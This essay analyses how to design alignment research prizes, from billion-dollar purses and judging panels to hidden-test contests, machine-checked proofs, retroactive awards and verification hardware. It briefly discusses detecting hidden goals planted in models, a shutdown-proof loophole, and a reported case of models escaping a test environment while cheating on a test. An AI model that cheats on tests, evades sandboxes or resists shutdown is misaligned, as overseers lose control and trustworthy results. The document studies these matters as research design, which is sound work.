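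ARC gave 24 honourable mentions to people who narrowly missed a full prize, and Harms named nine applicants who came close to getting a grant. If the winners of either contest were still publishing on alignment several years later and the near misses had moved on, that would be some evidence that the money kept them in the field. It would not show how many people a prize had attracted, since the winners and the near misses had all already decided to enter. To learn that, a funder would need to offer prizes on some topics and not on others, as the English agricultural society did, and count the newcomers to each.

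## Choices in designing an alignment prize

Alignment research prizes have paid out less than $1 million since 2017, and some people want a single prize hundreds of times as large. In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined the idea of a contest worth tens of millions of dollars or more and published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. The same year Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, asked what alignment result would deserve a $1 billion prize in his essay *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, but did not name such a result.

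### The argument for a very large prize

The case depends on four premises:

1. Alignment includes important questions that people outside the field could answer.
2. A very large purse would persuade those people to try.
3. Judges could recognise a correct answer.
4. If nobody finds an answer, the funder keeps the money and has lost little.

Karnofsky doubted that the field had found many questions of this kind. He thought much alignment research fitted academic traditions but avoided the hardest parts of the problem, while much of the rest tackled those parts in terms that even very intelligent outsiders could not follow. Almost none, in his view, tackled the hardest parts in a way that outsiders could understand. The situation has probably improved since then, because the economists and the physicist with grants from the Alignment Project evidently found something they could do. But a prize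 needs a good question from the start, which a grant does not, because a professor can use the grant to look for one.

The 2026 essay *Pulling on AI safety with money* argues for billions of dollars in pull funding and suggests how to find goals worth funding. The funder would first run a contest for ideas. Alignment researchers would then divide play money among the proposed goals to show how much they valued each one. As an illustration, the essay assigns $1.2 billion to an automated way of tracing how a neural network produces its output. Spending a few million dollars on this selection process seems sensible, though researchers who agree that a goal is worth $1.2 billion may still disagree about what would count as reaching it.

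Rethink Priorities roughly estimated how much work a large alignment prize would attract. It estimated that people had spent about 3.1 million hours on AI safety by 2022, and 7 million hours on the Millennium Prize Problems since 2000. Its middle guess was that an alignment contest would attract a fortieth as many hours as the Millennium problems, and it gave a 5% chance that the contest would attract a quarter as many.

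| Hours attracted | Cost per hour with a $1 billion purse | Cost per hour with a $100 million purse |
|---|---|---|
| 175,000 (middle guess) | $5,700 | $570 |
| 1.75 million (5% chance) | $570 | $57 |

The author spent about 16 hours on the investigation and warned readers to expect mistakes. The weakest number is the 7 million hours, which is seven times somebody else's guess for one of the problems. Mathematicians were also working on these problems long before anyone offered money for them, so they would probably have spent most of those hours anyway. The table is therefore little help in estimating how many hours a prize would add. It is more useful for showing that a larger prize can cost far more without necessarily drawing much more response. Rethink Priorities would have been surprised by a major difference in entries between a $100 million prize and a $1 billion one.

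Others doubt that money is the main attraction. Oscar Delaney's *AI safety prizes* (July 2026) sets out the arguments for and against prizes. Austin, a reader who replied to the forum version, thought that people who like prizes overrate a big pot of money and underrate the work of finding entrants and giving them fast feedback. He contrasted a blog's book-review contest, which had found good writers, with Open Philanthropy's highly paid essay contests, which he thought were less successful. Another reader answered that money can help a new prize gain prestige. Marie Buhl, a colleague of the Rethink Priorities author, worried that the people most attracted by money may not be the best researchers, since established computer scientists already earn a good deal.

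*Pulling on AI safety with money* expects investors to solve this by backing promising entrants in return for a share of the winnings, as they do with start-ups. But an investor who cares only about profit will not pay for the fun or the fame. Suppose ten equally good teams compete for $100 million, one of them is sure to win in five years, and investors want a return of 25% a year. Each team's chance is worth

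$100 million × 0.1 ÷ 1.25⁵ = $3.3 million today.

Investors will put at most $33 million into the ten teams, a third of the purse. Entrants for the Ansari X Prize spent perhaps six to ten times its purse because they wanted more than the prize money. Investors could help by funding capable people who have no savings, but a prize that relied on investors would have to be large for the amount of research it funded.

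Karnofsky acknowledged that an answer would be hard to recognise. It bothered him that he could not easily describe even a hypothetical experiment whose result would make him confident that an AI system was safe. Delaney likes prizes more than most writers on the subject do, but is still pessimistic about writing detailed technical criteria for alignment.

A prize can do harm even if nobody wins it. Karnofsky points out that a $1 billion prize would be designed to draw people away from their existing work, and that it would be unfortunate to launch one and then think of a better one. Rethink Priorities adds that a famous contest with no major result could damage the reputation of a young field. It also notes that the same money could pay very large salaries for people to work full-time, rather than for an occasional ten hours.

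Delaney expects progress in many small steps, and concludes that one big prize at the end is not the best approach. An adviser to Rethink Priorities likewise preferred several contests of $10 million to one of $100 million, because theorists, engineers, mathematicians and philosophers would respond to different problems. English agricultural shows provide some support for this view, since offering more prizes attracted more entrants but making each prize bigger did not. This evidence is about makers of ploughs and applies to alignment only by analogy, but it is better than the evidence for a $1 billion prize, which amounts to a guess. Even the $10 million contests would be large by official standards. The Office of Senator Cory Booker's *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a US bill that would have the National Science Foundation run AI prizes with a minimum of $1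 million.

### Five ways to decide who wins

The funder of an alignment prize has to decide what will win it. The five designs below differ most in how much of that decision the funder can make in advance.

| Design | Can the funder write the target down? | Who judges? | What work would it displace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A panel declares alignment solved | Only as "the panel agrees" | Senior alignment researchers | Other alignment theory, and the judges' own research |
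| A score on a hidden test | Yes, as a number | A computer, once people have written the test | Safety work that the test does not measure |
| A theorem with a machine-checked proof | Yes, exactly | A proof checker, once people have agreed the statement | Other mathematics, and time on AI systems that could do it |
| Awards judged years later | No, only the subject and the dates | A future jury | Less popular research, if entrants try to guess the jury's taste |
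| A purchase commitment for verification hardware | Mostly, as a specification | Engineers, hired attackers and the eventual users | Other work in hardware security |

### A panel that declares alignment solved

Delaney describes a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that would pay out only when a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed, with high certainty, that somebody had solved alignment. The funder could offer the prize without knowing what a solution would look like, but entrants wouldn't know either. Rethink Priorities thinks outsiders are unlikely to spend months on a problem if the test is whether five particular researchers like the answer.

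The panel's voting rule matters more than it might seem. Suppose each of seven judges decides independently, with an 80% chance of accepting a correct solution and a 20% chance of accepting a wrong one.

| Rule | Chance of accepting a correct solution | Chance of accepting a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of the seven agree | 97% | 3.3% |
| All seven agree | 21% | 0.001% |

A majority rule gives a correct solution a much better chance of winning, but people will also send in many wrong ones, and a majority will accept one or two of every 50 persuasive but mistaken entries on average. Unanimity nearly removes that risk, but someone with a correct solution then has only about a one-in-five chance of being paid and may not bother to enter. Real judges also read the same papers and talk to one another, so they would make many of the same mistakes, and unanimity would protect the funder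 less than the table suggests.

Delaney warns that entrants may learn to say what a panel wants to hear. An entrant could do this sincerely and still win with a useless plan. Suppose someone reads the judges' published work and writes a 400-page plan that answers every objection in it. After a year the judges have run out of objections and agree to pay. Two years later a developer trains a more capable system according to the plan, and the system fails in a way that nobody on the panel had thought of. Plausible ideas in this field often turn out to have counterexamples, as all the main ones in the ELK contest did, so a panel's failure to find a flaw is weaker evidence than it seems.

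This is the worst of the five designs for a large purse. That judgement is based on reasoning and a few cases such as ELK, since nobody has tried a prize of this kind.

### A score on a hidden test

In a hidden-test contest, the organisers score entries against answers that the entrants have not seen, as in the Netflix Prize and CASP. For an alignment version, the organisers might give all entrants the same AI models to practise on and ask for a program that detects whether a model has a hidden goal. They would train 200 test models, give half of them a hidden goal, and pay $5 million to the first entrant whose program sorted at least 95% of them correctly.

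The organisers planted the goals by putting 100 models through an extra round of training, which left faint traces in all of them. The winning program could score 98% by detecting those traces, and the entrants may not realise it. Such a program would be useless to the funder, who cares about harmful goals that a model picks up by accident during ordinary training, because it would find nothing in those models.

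Hiding the test cases does not help, because the hidden models carry the same traces as the public ones. The two halves of Netflix's hidden data had the same weakness. The organisers of an alignment prize could reduce it by asking several independent groups to plant goals in different ways, then scoring entries only on models from groups whose methods the entrants had never seen. Giving the harmless models an equal amount of extra training would also help. Both are ordinary precautions in experiments, so the recommendation does not rest on analogy alone. However, no one knows how closely any planted goal resembles a natural one.

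The organisers must also keep the test secret from the entrants' software. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a test.

A reader of *Pulling on AI safety with money* asked whether a problem with such a clear score needs a prize, since a funder could set AI agents to work on it directly. The author replied that AI agents do well when they can see their score improve step by step and worst when the goal is explicit but the method is unknown, and that prizes suit the second kind of problem. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem counts against the claim that AI agents do worst on such problems. A funder with a well-specified problem should now find out what it would cost to have AI agents attempt it before announcing a prize.

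### A theorem with a machine-checked proof

The same author named formal verification as the most obvious target for a prize. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property, whether the system is an existing model or a new one built to make the proof possible. If the proof is written in Lean, the judges need only agree that the theorem expresses the property they want.

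Suppose the prize is for designing an AI agent and proving that it will never stop a person from pressing its off switch. An entrant submits an agent that never does anything. The proof is 12 lines long and the checker accepts it, so the entrant has met the target.

The funder can close that loophole by also requiring the agent to do its task nearly as well as the best possible agent. The prize might then go to an agent that works well and permits shutdown in a small imaginary world, where it knows all the consequences of its actions in advance. To rule that out, someone has to describe mathematically how a real AI system is uncertain about the real world, which might be harder than producing the proof. Even the official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem left a loophole.

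Before opening the main contest, a funder could publish the draft theorem for three months and pay $20,000 to anyone who proves it in a way that defeats its purpose. The funder should also run AI provers on the draft. Rethink Priorities, which makes a similar suggestion about prize questions in general, would not launch a large prize until nearly all alignment researchers accepted the question, a survey of likely entrants was positive, and someone very sceptical of alignment prizes had tried to find flaws in the question. No one has tested whether these checks prevent bad targets, but they cost little compared with paying the wrong winner.

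Modest prizes are suitable for theorems. A correct proof about a simplified agent can be good research, and a funder can pay $100,000 for it without believing that it makes any existing system safe.

### Awards judged years later

With a retroactive prize, the organisers don't have to define a target in advance. Harms is already giving such prizes for work on corrigibility, and Austin favours something like a Nobel Prize for AI safety, with a trusted panel choosing each year's best work.

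A reader of Delaney's essay proposed the most elaborate version. The funder would reward whoever had done most to make things go well in each of ten years. A jury would judge each of those years ten times, once a year for the following decade, and award $10 million each time, for a total of 100 awards and $1 billion. Payments would start in the second year, peak at $100 million in the eleventh and end in the twentieth.

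Repeated judging limits how much of the prize money goes to research that is only briefly fashionable. Suppose a laboratory publishes a new way of reading a model's internal calculations. Within two years the method has produced 300 papers, and the first jury gives it $10 million. By the fifth year researchers have found that it misses most of what matters and have stopped using it. Later juries can give their awards to other work, whereas a single jury in the second year would have spent the whole sum on the failed method. As a real example of changing taste, Delaney mentions the decline of sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a network's activity into parts that people can interpret.

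Later juries know how things turned out, and may reward luck. They may also be unable to tell who prevented a disaster. A researcher deciding what to work on today has to predict the opinions of jurors the funder has not yet appointed. Delaney's reader says that "the whole game" is choosing the juries and getting them to describe what they would reward.

Retroactive prizes seem to suit alignment theory best, because researchers in the field cannot state the goal beforehand but can often agree later on which papers were useful. This judgement is based on the nature of the field rather than on evidence that such prizes change researchers' plans, and Harms's fund is too new to provide that evidence. Funders could start to gather it by asking researchers each year whether the prospect of an award had affected their choice of work, though people are not very reliable about their own motives.

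### A promise to buy verification hardware

Delaney thinks the most promising subject for a prize is hardware for verifying how AI chips are used, because engineers can specify much of what they need. The idea of refitting data centres comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligent AI until 2040. Under this agreement, companies could keep running finished models for their customers (inference) but could not freely train new ones. Each side would want to check that the other was complying. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, list "inference-only retrofit kits" among the things that hardware engineers could build now.

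One kind of device relies on a difference between training and inference. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data, but a model that is only answering questions in text needs to send very little out of the rack of computers it runs on. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes cables between racks that carry about 400 gigabytes a second. It suggests tapping the cables with simple devices that check that the rate stays below, for example, 100 kilobytes a second, which is a four-millionth of the original capacity.

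In an advance market commitment, a funder might promise to buy 10,000 of these devices at $20,000 each, a total of $200 million. The specification would cover accuracy, price, the effect on ordinary use and resistance to tampering. The grant round *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* gave priority to designs with strong security, because national governments might try to hack them. The device must also protect the operator's secrets. CNAS (2024), a think tank's report on this type of hardware, cites the Clipper chip, a security chip from the US National Security Agency with a back door that let officials read private data. A foreign data centre would have good reason to refuse a similar device.

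A device could meet all these requirements and still be useless. It could measure the flow of data perfectly and be impossible to tamper with, but developers might meanwhile have improved training methods in which each rack works mostly alone and exchanges compressed updates at long intervals. A forbidden training run could then stay under the limit, and the funder would own 10,000 devices that accurately measure the wrong quantity. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns more generally that checking only broad totals, such as the share of computing that goes to training, will probably not be enough.

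The specification should therefore state what the device must prevent as well as what it must measure, and a hired team should try to train a model despite it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a start on this. Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs test equipment that a government-funded team attacks, and the team publishes the results even when they are bad. Amodo also says it needs governments and companies to decide which claims matter most. They might want to know that a data centre is doing no training, that it is running a model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is following an agreed plan. Some tools can check only one of these, so a large purchase commitment now could lock in the wrong tool.

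*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, judges that checking compliance with rules on AI development in data centres looks possible within a few years with serious effort. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing and its division between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. But if engineers already know roughly how to do this, ordinary funding may be the better choice. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends a DARPA-style research programme or a dedicated research organisation. In Wright's analysis, contracts work best for incremental research that is likely to succeed, which supports IFP's recommendation for the early prototypes. A purchase commitment makes more sense for the later step from ten working devices to ten thousand cheap ones.

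Under the 2009 vaccine commitment, sponsors paid only if poor countries wanted the vaccine, so demand served as an additional test. A commitment to buy verification devices would lack that test, because hardly anyone will buy a device for verifying an agreement that does not exist, and a philanthropist's own bulk purchase would not show whether others wanted it. Amodo reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools of this kind, which suggests that some operators might install them. A funder could pay three-quarters of the price when a device passes its tests and the rest when a working data centre installs it. Making the whole payment depend on installation would be unfair to an engineering firm, because it has no control over whether governments sign a treaty.

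Drafting such terms takes money. *Pulling on AI safety with money* cites an estimate, from an AI model, that planning the vaccine commitment cost $1 million to $2 million, about a thousandth of the eventual $1.5 billion. Of the five designs, this one has the clearest target. But the product would help people enforce an agreement about AI, not make an AI system pursue the right goals, so the prize could succeed without producing anything that solves alignment.

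### Milestones and grants

Delaney recommends intermediate prizes for partial results and for "promising failures", on condition that the winners share what they found. The best precedent for rewarding partial results is the Netflix progress prizes, where rivals built on the methods that winners had to publish, but this was one contest with no comparison group. Nobody seems to have tested prizes for failures, and people could exploit them by submitting easy ones. To guard against this, the organisers could list ten approaches that experts take seriously and pay $50,000 for the first convincing demonstration that any of them does not work.

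An entrant without savings or computing power also needs money at the start. The Laude Institute, founded by the technology entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, combines push and pull funding in its Moonshots programme. A committee chooses eight teams and gives each $250,000 to develop a project for six months. The teams then compete for a $10 million round of funding. The US National Science Foundation is contributing $17.25 million.

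In *Oh Laude-y!* (2026), the scientist Joe Bak-Coleman compares the programme to a start-up accelerator, complete with a "Demo Day", and complains that the permitted topics favour research that industry wants. This complaint matters for alignment because AI companies and their staff would probably supply much of the money. He also points out that competitive funding in general can use up more research time than it provides, as when 300 people each spend a day applying for a fellowship that funds one year of research.

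That last point favours a short first stage. Two pages and a small test result would be enough to choose eight teams for grants, and anyone who didn't get one could still enter the main contest with their own money. The history of the longitude reward supports starting grants, since Harrison's work depended on grants for more than twenty years. A funder could offer credits instead of cash to teams that mainly need computing power. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for training and testing models.

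### Company staff and AI entrants

Delaney suggests limiting some prizes to people outside the leading AI companies, because academics and non-profit staff are more likely to respond to the money. A safety researcher at an AI company may already be paid to do the same work, in which case a prize changes nothing. But excluding the companies altogether would be a mistake when the funder needs the result itself. Their staff have access to the most capable models, and if one of them has a way to detect hidden goals, that method should be made public.

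A reasonable compromise would let company staff win the title but not the money. OpenAI does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize money, so publicity can be enough of an incentive for a company, though one company's behaviour is weak evidence. The rule might also discourage employees who work on an entry at weekends. The organisers could make an exception for people who show that their employer did not pay for the work.

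Few older contests say whether an AI system may enter. In 2007 the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 to anyone who found sign errors in his online notes. Nobody tried until 2026, when an AI agent emailed him six errors on behalf of a man called Arkadiy. Lisi wondered whether to disqualify the agent because it wasn't a person, or because the errors had entered the notes years after the contest began. He eventually paid, as he recounts in FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker*. He could treat the matter as a joke because only $100 was at stake, but the same two questions would end up in court if the prize were $10 million.

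Whether to allow AI entries depends on why the funder is offering the prize. A proof or a device is equally valuable whether or not a person produced it. But some contests exist to find people. Dwarkesh, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, says his $20,000 prize is meant to hire a research collaborator, and he would learn very little about a person who submitted an essay by an AI system, though he could interview the finalists. A funder who wants results should accept AI-produced entries, require a named person or organisation to take responsibility for each one, and limit how many each may submit. A ban on AI entries would be very hard to enforce.

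### Judges, and changes to the target

A contest with human judges costs a lot to run. *Contest for better AGI safety plans* proposes a small competition with a minimum budget of $50,000 to $75,000, of which only $15,000 to $25,000 is for prizes. Nearly as much would go to operations, and most of the rest to publicity, preliminary reviews and a safety margin. A $10 million contest would have lower expenses relative to its prizes, but judging would still take a good deal of experts' time.

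Finding independent judges is harder than paying them. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed publication, pays its reviewers, gives them a bonus for finishing early and prints a summary of the reviews with each paper. Its reviewers could also judge a prize, and published summaries would let losing entrants see the reasons for a decision. But the field is small, and the journal's boards include both Vanessa Kosoy, who won money in the AI Alignment Prize, and Paul Christiano, who funded it. A large prize would need some judges from neighbouring subjects, such as computer security or statistics, and a rule that nobody judges an entry that competes with their own approach. The case for that rule rests on an analogy with the longitude prize, where Maskelyne tested Harrison's watch while favouring a rival method, but few people would dispute it.

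Independent judges may also help protect researchers' reputations. Delaney notes that some researchers risk theirs by taking money from people who work at AI companies. The risk would be smaller if those donors paid into a prize with clear criteria and had no say in the result.

Alignment research changes quickly, so a prize that lasts five years will need some way to revise its target. Such revisions can go badly. *Pulling on AI safety with money* describes a past contest in which XPRIZE introduced new rules halfway through and many teams dropped out. Several of the remaining teams passed the objective tests but failed a subjective judgement at the end. XPRIZE awarded no grand prize, and the contestants were furious.

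Rethink Priorities considers a contest that repeats about every six months, with new questions as priorities change. Six months is short for serious research, so a yearly cycle may be better. The funder would promise not to change the target within a cycle, announce any change three months before the next one, and pay a fixed sum to teams that could show substantial work towards a dropped target. If XPRIZE had had such a rule in 2013, it could have cancelled its genomics prize without leaving its two registered teams with nothing. The support for this rule again comes from a few cases that went badly, not from a study comparing contests with different rules.

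### When to pay

Delaney argues that a funder whose investments are growing fast should prefer prizes to grants, because it pays later. At a return of 20% a year, $1 million becomes

$1 million × 1.2⁵ = $2.49 million

after five years. The funder can therefore announce a prize of about $2.5 million today and set aside only $1 million for it. Delaney thinks that this could easily more than double what the money achieves.

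A reader objected that the entrants would also prefer to have the money now. Suppose an entrant discounts future money at 20% a year, so that $1.20 in a year's time is worth $1 to her now, perhaps because she could earn 20% too. Then $2.49 million in five years is worth $1 million to her today. The larger prize attracts her no more than an immediate $1 million would. If r is the funder's yearly return, d the entrant's discount rate and t the number of years, each dollar set aside is worth

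((1 + r) ÷ (1 + d))ᵗ

dollars to the entrant.

| Entrant's discount rate | What $1 million set aside for five years is worth to the entrant today |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1.5 million |
| 20% | $1.0 million |
| 30% | $0.7 million |

The objection is correct, so waiting helps only if the funder's money grows faster than the entrants discount the future. That may be true when the funder owns shares in a private AI company and the entrants are professors with secure salaries who could not have bought such shares. It is probably false for a graduate student with rent to pay, and for a start-up whose investors want 25% a year. No one appears to have measured the discount rates of alignment researchers, so the argument that waiting brings a financial gain depends on an assumption about those rates.

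Entrants must also consider that the funder may be unable to pay. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed or informed its views about AI. FTX went bankrupt during the contest. Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the prizes now seemed very unlikely to be paid and advising entrants to save their work for Open Philanthropy's contest. If an entrant puts the chance of payment at 70%, the $1.0 million in the table is worth $0.7 million. A funder can avoid most of this discount by placing the prize money with an independent trustee, but the trustee would probably choose safer investments and give up some of the growth that made waiting attractive.

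A better reason to delay part of the payment is that judges will know more in five years about which results were useful. Delaney also expects advanced AI systems to take over some of the evaluation. A funder could pay half of an award within a year and the other half after a second review, which would give a student something to live on and still reward work that lasted.

### Entries that make AI more capable

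A safety prize can also speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe. Rethink Priorities suggested this could happen if entrants who do not understand the risks discover something dangerous, or if talented people who came for the prize become interested in making AI more powerful. It was unsure how to prevent either.

But many useful methods make a model both safer to use and easier to sell. A technique that makes it follow complicated instructions more reliably is one example. Thinking Machines Lab hopes that some skills favour defence over attack. In computer security, for example, detecting attacks and strengthening systems may help defenders more than attackers. The lab presents this as a hypothesis and is offering credits to researchers who will test it.

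The organisers of a hidden-test contest can give every entrant the same model, so that nobody wins merely by building a stronger one. They could also disqualify any entry that improves the model's performance on ordinary tasks, but entrants could easily evade this rule by weakening the model slightly before submitting it and removing the handicap afterwards. The rule would also exclude some of the best safety work. Judges would do better to examine each entry's effect on capability themselves and weigh it against the safety benefit.

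They also need to do this before anyone publishes the entry, which conflicts with tying payments to publication. If a result looks dangerous, the rules could let a small group of judges read it in confidence and delay or limit its release. The entrant should still receive the full prize, because otherwise someone who found a dangerous method would lose the money by being careful with it.
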